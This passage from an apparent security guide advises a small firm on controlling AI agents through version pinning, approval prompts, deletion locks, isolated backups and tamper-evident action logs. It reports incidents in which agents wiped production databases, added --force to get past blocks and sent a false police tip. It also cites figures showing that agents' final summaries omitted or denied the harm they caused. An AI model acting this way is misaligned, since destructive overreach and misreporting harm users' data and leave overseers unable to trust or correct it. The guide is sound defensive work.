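This test covers one scenario, but the result should hold for any change to the description, because the comparison doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The comparison offers no protection if the author changes the code but not the description, as the developer of postmark-mcp could have done. For a server on the laptop, Copperbeck can also check a hash of the program's files. It can't do that for a server that someone else runs on the internet, whose owner can replace the code at any time, so a narrow credential matters more there.

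### A short list, pinned versions and a waiting period

Copperbeck can start by listing the MCP servers and skills its agents may use and naming one employee to approve additions. NVIDIA recommends allowing packages only from vetted repositories and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses, which its testers used to deliver malicious code. However, attackers also publish on the official registries, and one approved package may install dozens of others that nobody at Copperbeck has looked at.

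Pinning means installing an exact version instead of the newest one. For packages, a lock file records the version and hash of everything the project installs, including the packages' own dependencies. `npm ci` installs exactly what the file lists. Many MCP configuration files name a server without a version, so Copperbeck should add the version. Copperbeck can also copy approved skills into its own repository, where their authors can't change them.

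Pinning would have protected an existing postmark-mcp user from the malicious release. It can't help a team that pins an already malicious version, because a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The agent can also update the lock file when it adds a package, so a colleague should review every change to that file.

A waiting period covers part of this gap. Some package managers, including pnpm, can refuse to install any version newer than a set age. Even a one-day wait would have kept Copperbeck from installing the backdoored LiteLLM versions, which were gone after three hours. The wait only helps if somebody else finds the problem before it ends. There is no good evidence on the best length, but seven days is a reasonable start for a company that rarely needs new features immediately.

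Pinning and waiting both delay security fixes. If a package's developers fix a serious flaw on Monday, attackers can study the fix and start exploiting the flaw while Copperbeck waits until the following Monday. Pinning versions without a routine for updating them can delay the fix indefinitely. Copperbeck should update its pins once a month and let a developer skip the wait for an urgent fix. Attackers can present a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the developer should confirm it in the project's official security notice, then allow only that exact version.

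## Approvals and backups for actions that cannot be undone

Even with narrow credentials and isolation, an agent can make mistakes with the access it needs for its work. If a change is easy to reverse, Copperbeck can let the agent make it without approval and fix any mistakes afterward. If not, a person should approve the action first, and the company needs a backup of any data the action could destroy.

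### Which actions someone can reverse

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever made the change can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An edit to a file in Git usually meets all three, although Git can restore only what someone has committed. An email sent to the wrong clinic fails the third, even if Copperbeck deletes its own copy.

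A team may be able to make up for an action even when it cannot restore the exact earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions compensatable and gives the example of a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message. The table sorts some actions that Copperbeck's agents might take.

| Action | Who can reverse it | What that costs | Before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
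| Edit a committed file | The agent or any developer | Seconds | No approval |
| Change one appointment | Copperbeck or the clinic | A few minutes, perhaps a call to the patient | No approval, up to a daily limit |
| Issue a refund | The clinic, if it agrees to pay again | An awkward request, possibly the money | Approval above a small amount |
| Delete live records | Someone with access to a backup | Hours of work, plus any changes since the last copy | Approval |
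| Give someone new access | An administrator | Seconds to change the setting, but not what the person did with the access | Approval |
| Publish code or records | Nobody, once an outsider has a copy | Not possible | Approval |

Copperbeck requires approval for deleting live data, making payments, publishing and changing permissions. Permission changes need approval because an agent that can widen its own access can get around the other three rules. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS labels every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management, so permission changes are easy to find there.

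The company should write this list itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in four other countries, advises that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. It also recommends classifying actions by impact and likelihood as well as reversibility. Changing one appointment is easy to reverse, but changing 5,000 appointments would disrupt every clinic before anyone could fix them.

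A longer list of actions that need approval would produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded tasks under a policy that required approval for most actions an agent couldn't restore exactly. The policy would have interrupted people 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per task. Sorting the actions also takes judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with help from an AI model and left only 75 unchanged. Most of the others moved to a more severe class.

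### How well approval works with an ideal user

In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, no harm occurred when the agent had to get confirmation from a simulated user who approved only actions requested in the task.

| Model | Harmful sessions with confirmation | Tasks finished with confirmation | Tasks finished without any defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 27 | 7 of 27 (26%) | 94 of 234 (40%) |
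| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 27 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 143 of 250 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 27 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 154 of 234 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 27 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 120 of 234 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 of 27 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 134 of 234 (57%) |

With only 27 sessions per model, the true harm rate for any one model could still be as high as about 12%. The researchers also didn't try to defeat the confirmation step, though they did try to defeat most of the other defenses.

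GPT-5.6-luna finished far fewer tasks with confirmation, probably because it stopped to wait for an answer or because the user declined a step that the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share. But the sessions with and without confirmation covered different tasks, so we can't tell from the table whether approval slows agents down.

The simulated user knew exactly what the task required and judged the last request as carefully as the first. The results are therefore roughly the best that approval can achieve, and real people do much worse.

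### Why people approve too much

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

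The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than Ruth would be with Copperbeck's own database. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But the decline during the session fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

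Fatigue isn't the only reason people approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately allowed about 40% of the excessive ones, after far fewer prompts than a developer may see in a day. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved so many of the requests that about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Copperbeck should forbid actions it never needs an agent to take, such as deleting a repository, instead of requiring approval for them.

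Approval prompts also often leave out what a person needs to know to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

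### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

The deletion of DataTalks.Club's production database in February 2026 shows that a person can watch an agent closely and still let it do something disastrous. The site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems. Terraform records the systems it manages in a state file.

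1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform setup as his course platform. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
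4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted the whole platform, including all the automated backups that Grigorev could see and a database with two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

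Grigorev would probably have approved the final command if asked, because he already believed it would delete only duplicates. He might have stopped it if he had seen a list of what it would delete, because the live database would have been on it. Terraform can produce such a list, and Grigorev now reads it and runs the commands himself.

Copperbeck's approval requests should likewise name the database, the number of records and the age of the newest backup. Copperbeck can also have developers approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people read plans more carefully than individual requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

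For ordinary commands, Copperbeck can use Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several plans, including Team, so a company that relies on permission prompts should check its settings. In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of Claude going beyond its instructions, auto mode missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request such as "clean up the PR" as permission for something drastic. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

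### What a warning to the agent can do

Wang and colleagues also tested warnings addressed to the agent. They gave each model the rebuilt incidents in which it had caused harm most often, then changed one thing at a time.

| What the researchers added | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98%, depending on the model |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
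| A note after each tool output naming the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note after each tool output naming the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit scenario, the most effective note was a warning that the tests drop the production database. A note repeating the code freeze helped much less, probably because the agent didn't realize that running the tests would violate the freeze. Copperbeck's scripts can similarly print a specific warning, such as "this command erases every booking in the live database", instead of a general reminder to be careful.

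However, someone must know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and by then it is usually better to remove the hazard. Warnings also fail to stop some models. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still took the harmful step when the hazard was spelled out just beforehand.

A badly written warning can help an agent do damage. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that many database tools block a dangerous command with an error message that names the option for skipping the block, such as `--force`. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden works for Prisma, which sells database tools and is promoting a version without some of these commands, but anyone can check the wording of the messages.

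### Locks that the agent cannot remove

A service such as GitHub or AWS can block an action even if the agent's settings allow it and a tired user approves it. Copperbeck needs this protection for its code, data and money.

On GitHub, a protected branch is a version of the code with rules about who can change it and how. Copperbeck protects its main version so that nobody can delete it, overwrite its history or change it without a colleague's review. Private repositories need a paid plan for this. Three settings matter when agents have their own accounts:

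- By default, anyone who can write to the repository can give the required approval, and that includes `ruth-agent`. Copperbeck should require approval from a "code owner" and list only its five employees as owners.
- A new change should cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise, an agent could add code after a colleague has reviewed the rest.
- The rules should apply to administrators too, in case an agent gets hold of an administrator's login.

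AWS offers deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns it off. Grigorev turned it on after his loss, in both AWS and Terraform, but notes that a command can turn it off again. The protection is therefore much stronger if the agent's login can't change the database's settings. At Copperbeck this matters most for the publishing job, the only automated job with access to the live AWS account.

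Deletion protection covers the database as a whole but not the tables inside it, which an agent can still erase by mistake. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database. The command needs a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma erases at the start of each run, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma erased the live database without asking for confirmation.

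The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the command dropped all 22 tables and that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. People can make the same mistake. In *Production Data Loss*, a May 2026 post on Railway's help forum, yura250292 reported losing a live database to the same command and did not mention an agent.

Copperbeck can block this kind of accident with database permissions. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary login generally can't drop a table that belongs to another login. The booking software can therefore use a login that reads and changes records but owns no tables, while a developer keeps the owner's login for structural changes. Agents can try those changes on the test database. The restricted login could still delete every record in a table, so Copperbeck needs backups too.

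Spending caps limit the damage from payments. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes an agent that sent cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 because it confused the units. Copperbeck limits the support agent to $40 per refund and five refunds a day, so a mistake or a malicious ticket can cost at most $200 a day. Without the daily limit, an agent could issue hundreds of small refunds. The tool that sends refunds to the payment service should enforce both limits, and the agent should have no other way to reach that service.

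Cloud bills are harder to cap. AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be hours old, so an agent could start expensive servers long before anyone gets a warning. Copperbeck can limit which servers the agents' test account may start and how many. It can limit spending on the language model by buying prepaid credit and turning off automatic top-ups.

### A backup the agent cannot reach

AWS's automated backups can restore a database to almost any recent minute, which makes them the best remedy for small mistakes. But they belong to the same account as the database, and at DataTalks.Club they disappeared along with it, as PocketOS's backups had disappeared with their volume. Copperbeck therefore also needs a copy that an agent can't delete even with full control of the live account. It can set one up in a day or two:

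1. **Open a separate account.** Copperbeck creates an AWS account that it uses only for backups. Two employees can log in, from a browser that the agents can't use.
2. **Use a separate credential.** Every night, a job exports the live database and uploads it to the backup account. The job's credential can add files there but can't read or delete them.
3. **Set a retention lock.** AWS can refuse to delete or overwrite a stored file for a fixed period. In the strictest mode, even the account's administrators can't shorten it. Copperbeck chooses 30 days.
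4. **Test a restore.** Once a month, an employee builds a working database from the newest copy and times how long it takes.

The company should encrypt the copies, because they contain patients' records, and keep the encryption key in the backup account. If the only key were in the live account, deleting that key would make every backup unreadable. If a clinic asks Copperbeck to erase a patient's data, the data will remain in the locked copies for up to 30 more days, so the company should check that its contracts and privacy law allow this.

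Grigorev tests his backups every night. An automated process builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database but keeps it until the next day as a spare. A monthly test is more realistic for Copperbeck. Besides counting rows, the employee should look up the newest booking, because if the backup job failed three weeks ago, the latest copy may be readable but missing three weeks of bookings.

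### How much a restore loses

If Copperbeck makes a copy at regular intervals and the database disappears at a random moment, then

average loss = interval ÷ 2

and the worst case is one full interval. Suppose the clinics make 600 booking changes a day, spread evenly, and staff need a minute to find and re-enter each one.

| | Daily copy | Weekly copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 12 hours, 300 changes | 3.5 days, 2,100 changes |
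| Worst loss | 24 hours, 600 changes | 7 days, 4,200 changes |
| Staff time to re-enter the average loss | 5 hours | 35 hours |
| Staff time to re-enter the worst loss | 10 hours | 70 hours |

Restoring the database might take half an hour in either case. Most of the difference in recovery time comes from re-entering bookings, which is possible only if the clinics still have a record of them. Daily copies are therefore well worth the small extra storage cost.

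The time of day a backup runs matters too. Grigorev's backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m., so the newest copy was 21 hours old. Dental clinics make most of their bookings during the day, so a data loss at 5 p.m. would erase nearly a full day's changes at Copperbeck. A second backup at lunchtime would save roughly half of them.

Sometimes nobody notices the damage for days. If an agent deletes one clinic's records on Monday and the clinic calls on Thursday, restoring Monday's copy over the live database would erase three days of bookings for every other clinic. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem in small experiments with files, where restoring an earlier version erased whatever someone else had added since. Copperbeck should restore the old copy as a second database, then move only the missing records into the live one. If nobody notices within 30 days,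 the last good copy may already be gone, so the company should also keep one copy from each month for longer.

Backups don't help if an agent sends data to the wrong person. Copperbeck can restore a patient list that an agent deleted, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent posts the list in a public repository. It has to prevent disclosure by limiting which records the agent can read and where it can send them, and by having a person read anything unusual before it goes out.

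## Recording what the agent did

After an agent deletes or discloses something, Copperbeck needs to know which records to restore, which credential to revoke and which clinics to tell. It can learn this only from an action log, a time-stamped record of what the agent did, what it acted on, which credential it used and what happened as a result. A log does not prevent damage by itself, and even a perfect one would not have stopped PocketOS from losing its database in nine seconds.

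### Three records of one action

Suppose Ruth's agent fixes the late reminders, then deletes a branch (a separate line of work in Git) that looks finished but contains a colleague's unmerged work. The agent writes in its summary, "Fixed the reminder bug and tidied up the repository." The harness's transcript contains the command `git push origin --delete reminder-timezone` and GitHub's reply. GitHub's activity page shows that the account `ruth-agent` deleted the branch at 14:32.

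| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves out | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | What the model wrote about its work | Anything the model missed or didn't mention | The model decides what goes into it |
| Harness transcript | Which tool calls the model made, and what text came back | Anything a command did without printing it | Any program running under the same laptop account, including the agent |
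| Service's record | That GitHub, AWS or the database accepted a request, when, and from which account | The reason for the request; anything that stayed on the laptop | The service, and sometimes the customer's administrator |

Copperbeck needs both the transcript and the services' records, because each contains information the other lacks. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the transcript would show that the agent ran the tests to check a repair and what results came back, but only a database log would show the command that wiped the live table.

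A service's record also doesn't establish who was behind a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn in their guidance that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

### Why the agent's summary is weak evidence

In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These figures cover only harmful sessions, so they don't measure how often agents' summaries are wrong in general. But Copperbeck would most need an accurate summary when a session had caused harm.

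The figures also combine denials with omissions, and many of the omissions probably happened because the agent never noticed the damage. An agent that runs the tests and sees them pass will truthfully report that they passed, even if the tests also erased live records. Asking the agent for more detail won't help if its conversation contains no record of the loss.

The Australian guidance recommends checking agents' reports against system logs. Copperbeck can still use an agent's summary to learn what the agent was trying to do. If the summary includes an important claim, such as "the backup finished", an employee should look for the backup itself.

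### What to put in each entry

A useful log entry needs eight fields. This one describes the deleted branch.

| Field | What to record | Copperbeck's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time in one time zone, to the second | 2026-12-01 14:32:07 UTC |
| Agent | The agent's account, product and model version | `ruth-agent`, with the versions of Claude Code and the model |
| Responsible person | The employee who started the task | Ruth |
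| Task | A ticket number and the session's identifier | Issue 418, late reminders; session `7c1e` |
| Action | The exact operation | Delete branch |
| Target | The full name, including whether it is live or a test | `copperbeck/booking`, branch `reminder-timezone` |
| Credential | The token's name, never the token | `ruth-agent-write` |
| Result | Succeeded, failed or refused, and who approved it | Succeeded; no approval required |

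The log should give the target's full name because agents often act on the wrong target. An entry that reads "deleted volume" could describe a harmless cleanup in staging or the loss of PocketOS's database. The log should also include refused actions, since a series of refusals may mean that an agent is trying to get around its limits.

The model version and session identifier help someone reconstruct the incident. Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include the model and its version, the standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. Copperbeck doesn't have to copy all of this into the log if the session identifier leads to the full transcript.

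None of Copperbeck's existing records contains all eight fields. GitHub can supply the time, account, action and target, and the transcript supplies the task. The responsible person comes from a list that matches each agent's account to an employee. A short script can combine these sources. Copperbeck wrote the support agent's refund and clinic-lookup tools itself, so those tools can write a complete entry each time they run. Ordinary file edits don't need entries, because Git already keeps their history.

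Copperbeck can attribute actions only because each agent has its own account. Otherwise, it would have to compare every action with the transcripts to separate Ruth's from her agent's. Git lets anyone type any name as the author of a commit, so Copperbeck should rely instead on the account that uploads the commit, which GitHub checks. Ruth also has to stay out of the agent's account.

### Building the log in about a day

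Copperbeck can put most of this together from services it already pays for.

1. **Turn on the services' own records.** GitHub keeps an organization audit log without any setup. AWS's CloudTrail shows the last 90 days of changes to an account and can send a continuous copy to storage. PostgreSQL doesn't log commands by default, so Copperbeck sets it to log every command that changes data or tables.
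2. **Collect the transcripts.** Claude Code keeps them on the laptop in `~/.claude/projects/`. Codex keeps one file per session in `~/.codex/sessions/`, and *Codex CLI Log Files and Debug Tracing* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that it contains the prompts, the model's responses, the tool calls and their results.
3. **Copy everything daily to storage the agent can't write to.** The AWS account that Copperbeck opened for backups will do, with a separate upload credential and the same kind of retention lock.
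4. **Decide how long to keep it.** No good evidence favors a particular period. One year for service records and short log entries, and 90 days for full transcripts, would be a reasonable start, because transcripts contain far more sensitive material.

*Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) includes a short script that copies Codex sessions to AWS storage. It copies only the current day's folder, so if it runs at 11 p.m. each night, it will never copy a session that starts at 11:30. Copperbeck should have it copy the last seven days' folders each time. If an agent runs in a container, the script also has to copy the transcripts from there, or they may be lost when someone deletes the container.

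The script should run under a laptop account that the agent can't use. Otherwise the agent could read the upload credential or stop the script. The Australian guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs updates has broad access to an organization's computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it.

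### How long the products keep their records

Copperbeck can't rely on the original records, because several disappear within weeks. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Governance* and *Configuration Reference* pages, and GitHub's documentation, including *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*.

| Record | How long it lasts | How to copy it |
|---|---|---|
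| Claude Code transcripts | 30 days on the laptop by default, adjustable | Copy the files or turn on live export |
| Codex's saved history | No size limit unless the user sets one, which drops the oldest entries | Copy the files or turn on live export |
| Codex's company-wide audit logs | 30 days | OpenAI's Compliance API |
| GitHub organization audit log | 180 days | An owner downloads it as JSON or CSV |
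| GitHub's log of Git activity | 7 days on Enterprise Cloud; not available on Free or Team | Automatic streaming, for enterprises |
| GitHub build logs | 90 days by default, up to 400 for private repositories | GitHub's API |

The company-wide Codex logs won't help Copperbeck much. OpenAI lists them under its Enterprise and Edu plans, and they don't include Codex use through an API key.

GitHub's best records also require a larger plan. GitHub recommends that enterprises stream their audit logs to a separate system, but other organizations can't. On the Team plan, Copperbeck can't see API activity either. An owner can instead download the audit log every month, entering a start date to include events more than three months old. To record pushes and deleted branches, Copperbeck can use webhooks, which are messages that GitHub sends to a customer's server when an event occurs. The server can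 write each one to the log within seconds.

Build logs need copying too, because a program with the right permission can delete them through GitHub's API. If the build agent deleted the log of its own run, the organization's owners could still see a record of the deletion in the audit log, which only they can open.

### Sending events as they happen

A nightly copy gives an agent up to a day to change its transcript first. Both Claude Code and Codex can send events to another machine as they occur, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. By default, Claude Code sends its log events every five seconds. The export is off in both products until someone turns it on, and it needs a program on the other machine to receive the events.

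The exported events record how each action got permission, which is hard to reconstruct later. According to OpenAI, Codex's events show whether the decision came from the user or from a saved setting. Claude Code makes the same distinction and also numbers its events in order, so a gap in the numbers means some are missing.

Claude Code's export hides the user's prompts and the details of tool calls by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page. With those defaults, the log would show that the agent ran a shell command but not which one, so Copperbeck couldn't use it to identify the deleted branch. Copperbeck should turn on tool details and leave the prompts hidden. It should put these settings in Claude Code's managed settings, which override a developer's own, along with the export's destination and the setting that turns the export on. If it fixed only the destination, a developer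 could still switch the export off.

For supervised work on a laptop, copying the files is enough to begin with. The live export is more useful for agents that run unattended, because nobody is watching when something goes wrong.

### Linking entries with hashes

Copying a log protects the copy, but it doesn't show whether someone changed the log beforehand. Hash-chaining makes many such changes visible. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

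hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | What goes into the calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:29, `ruth-agent` uploaded a fix | Entry 1 | `a41f` |
| 2. 14:32, `ruth-agent` deleted branch `reminder-timezone` | `a41f` + entry 2 | `7c02` |
| 3. 14:40, `ruth-agent` opened pull request 419 | `7c02` + entry 3 | `e95b` |

If someone changes "deleted" to "renamed" in entry 2, its hash becomes `30d8`, which doesn't match the stored `7c02`. If that person also replaces the stored hash with `30d8`, entry 3 stops matching, because its hash depends on `7c02`. Removing entry 2, swapping two entries or inserting a new one also breaks the chain.

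Removing entry 3 doesn't break the chain, since the first two entries still match. A chain also can't be used to detect that the agent or script wrote a false entry, or that an action was never logged.

An administrator who holds the only copy can rewrite the whole log. They change entry 2, recalculate its hash and then the hash of entry 3. This takes a fraction of a second, and every link in the new chain matches. The last hash is no longer `e95b`, but nobody can tell unless they kept `e95b` somewhere else.

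Copperbeck can solve this by having its script email the latest hash to all five employees every night. Anyone can then check the log against an old email, which also reveals any entries missing from the end. Ganesan proposes something similar for the Agent Authenticator. Every service the agent contacts would receive the latest hash, and an outside register would store it from time to time. Dedicated hardware would also sign each record. Ganesan calls the result tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, because an administrator could still stop the recording but would leave a provable gap.

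A small team with locked daily copies of its log doesn't need to build a hash chain first, because if someone edits last month's log, it will no longer match the locked copy. A chain is more useful if the team has no locked storage, or if a customer wants to check the log without trusting Copperbeck. CloudTrail can produce linked hashes for AWS's records with a single setting.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

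Any secret that an agent's tools read or print stays in the transcript. Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text, and according to Anthropic, only the operating system's file permissions protect them. If a team collects the transcripts of seven agents in one place, a thief who gets in can find all of those secrets there.

Copperbeck should therefore run a secret scanner over the transcripts and replace anything it finds with a label such as "removed: AWS key". This has to happen before the upload, because the retention lock prevents anyone from deleting the file afterward. If a secret gets through, the company has to revoke it.

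Once the nightly copies work reliably, Copperbeck can also keep transcripts on the laptops for less time, perhaps seven days. Claude Code has a command, `claude purge`, that deletes a project's transcripts immediately, and a setting that stops it from saving any. The setting protects secrets but leaves nothing to investigate, so a missing transcript doesn't mean the agent did nothing.

The support agent's transcripts contain patients' names and appointments. The database log also contains patients' details, because it records the commands that add bookings. Copperbeck should encrypt the transcripts and the database log, let only two employees open them, and delete them on schedule. The agent's short log entries should identify a booking by number and leave out the patient's name and message.

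### Activity that the harness can't see

The harness records the commands it starts and the text they return, but not what other programs started by those commands do. If Ruth's agent installs a package whose installation script uploads a file without printing anything, the transcript shows only the installation. Claude Code's live export would miss the upload too, because the programs Claude Code starts don't inherit its export settings. GitHub's build logs also capture only what each step prints, so they omit network connections, file changes and background programs. GitHub destroys its hosted build machines after each job.

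Copperbeck can recover some of this from outside the agent. The proxy that enforces the network allowlist can log every domain a sandboxed program tries to reach. GitHub, AWS and the database record the requests they receive, whichever program sent them. The company may have no record of changes that stay on the laptop, which is another reason to run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine.

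### What it costs

Storing transcripts is cheap. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts on one computer in October 2025. If each of Copperbeck's five developers produced that much every month, a year's transcripts would total about 23 GB, which would cost roughly 50 cents a month to store at AWS's standard price.

The volume makes the log harder to use, though. The Australian guidance notes that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, so important details are hard to find. Copperbeck therefore writes short entries for consequential actions and reads the full transcript only to investigate one of them. Logging every database read would also add many more entries and could slow the booking software. Copperbeck can instead log only changes in the database and have the clinic-lookup tool record each set of patient records that the support agent opens.

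## Reviewing the logs on a schedule

A log is useful only if somebody reads it. If Copperbeck doesn't schedule time for this, its staff will probably open the log only after a clinic complains. Some harmful actions never lead to a complaint because the people affected don't know about them.

### The police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website didn't describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False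 Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

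A weekly review would have given someone a chance to notice the tip within seven days. The reviewer might still have missed it, since the model had broken no explicit rule. More frequent reviews also wouldn't have shortened the nine days between finding the tip and telling the police, because that delay depends on who has to act on a finding and how soon.

### How long an event waits

If a team reviews its log every *T* days and events happen at random times, then

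average wait = *T* ÷ 2

and the longest wait is *T*.

| Review | Average wait | Longest wait | Staff time per year, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12 hours | 1 day | 183 hours |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 26 hours |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 6 hours |
| Quarterly | 45 days | 91 days | 2 hours |

The last column understates the time needed for monthly and quarterly reviews, because each has more to cover, and overstates the time needed for daily reviews.

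Reviews are most useful when the damage grows with time. Suppose Copperbeck's support agent starts adding another patient's phone number to one reply a day. A weekly review would come after three or four disclosures on average, and a quarterly one after about 45.

Some problems stay in place until somebody fixes them, such as a forgotten token or a permission that an agent no longer needs. A reviewer who overlooks one of these gets another chance the next week. If each review finds the problem with probability *c*, the average wait is

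*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2)

because the first review comes after *T*/2 on average, and each miss adds another *T*. With weekly reviews and a 50% chance of noticing, a forgotten token lasts 10.5 days on average. A single bad session is different, because it appears only in one week's log. If the reviewer misses it that week, perhaps nobody will ever find it.

Reviews can also reveal patterns. Getting around a blocked website once may look like ordinary problem-solving, but if an agent does it four times in a week, either the block doesn't work or the agent needs access that nobody has given it.

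A scheduled review is too slow to stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted the database in nine seconds. But a review that listed new credentials might have found the overbroad token before the agent did.

### Official baselines and what small firms do

The CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security, recommend reviewing audit logs at least weekly, but only for organizations in the second and third of three groups. The requirements for the first group, intended as a minimum for everyone, are to collect logs, give them enough storage and write down a process that covers reviewing them, with no set interval. Copperbeck is small enough for the first group, but it holds patients' records, which is a good reason to review its logs weekly anyway.

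CIS says it recommends this because many organizations keep logs for compliance but rarely analyze them, which sometimes lets attackers control machines for months or years. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide*, published in April 2026, applies the same controls to agents. A team that buys a logging tool still has to review the logs. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* gives the company's own toolkit the top rating for collecting logs but only "Partial" for reviewing them, because the toolkit has searches and dashboards but no automated review.

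There is little direct evidence on how often small firms read their logs. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT and the Home Office, two UK government departments, 33% of businesses monitored user activity and 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year. In figures from INE, Spain's statistics institute, 34% of firms with 10 to 49 employees had a system for detecting suspicious activity, compared with 82% of those with 250 or more. A firm can have monitoring without anyone looking at the results, so the share that reviews logs on a schedule is probably lower.

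One likely reason is that security is nobody's main job at a small firm. In the UK survey, the person most responsible for security held an IT role in only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. A log review at such a firm has to be short enough to fit around someone's other work.

### Why a random sample catches so little

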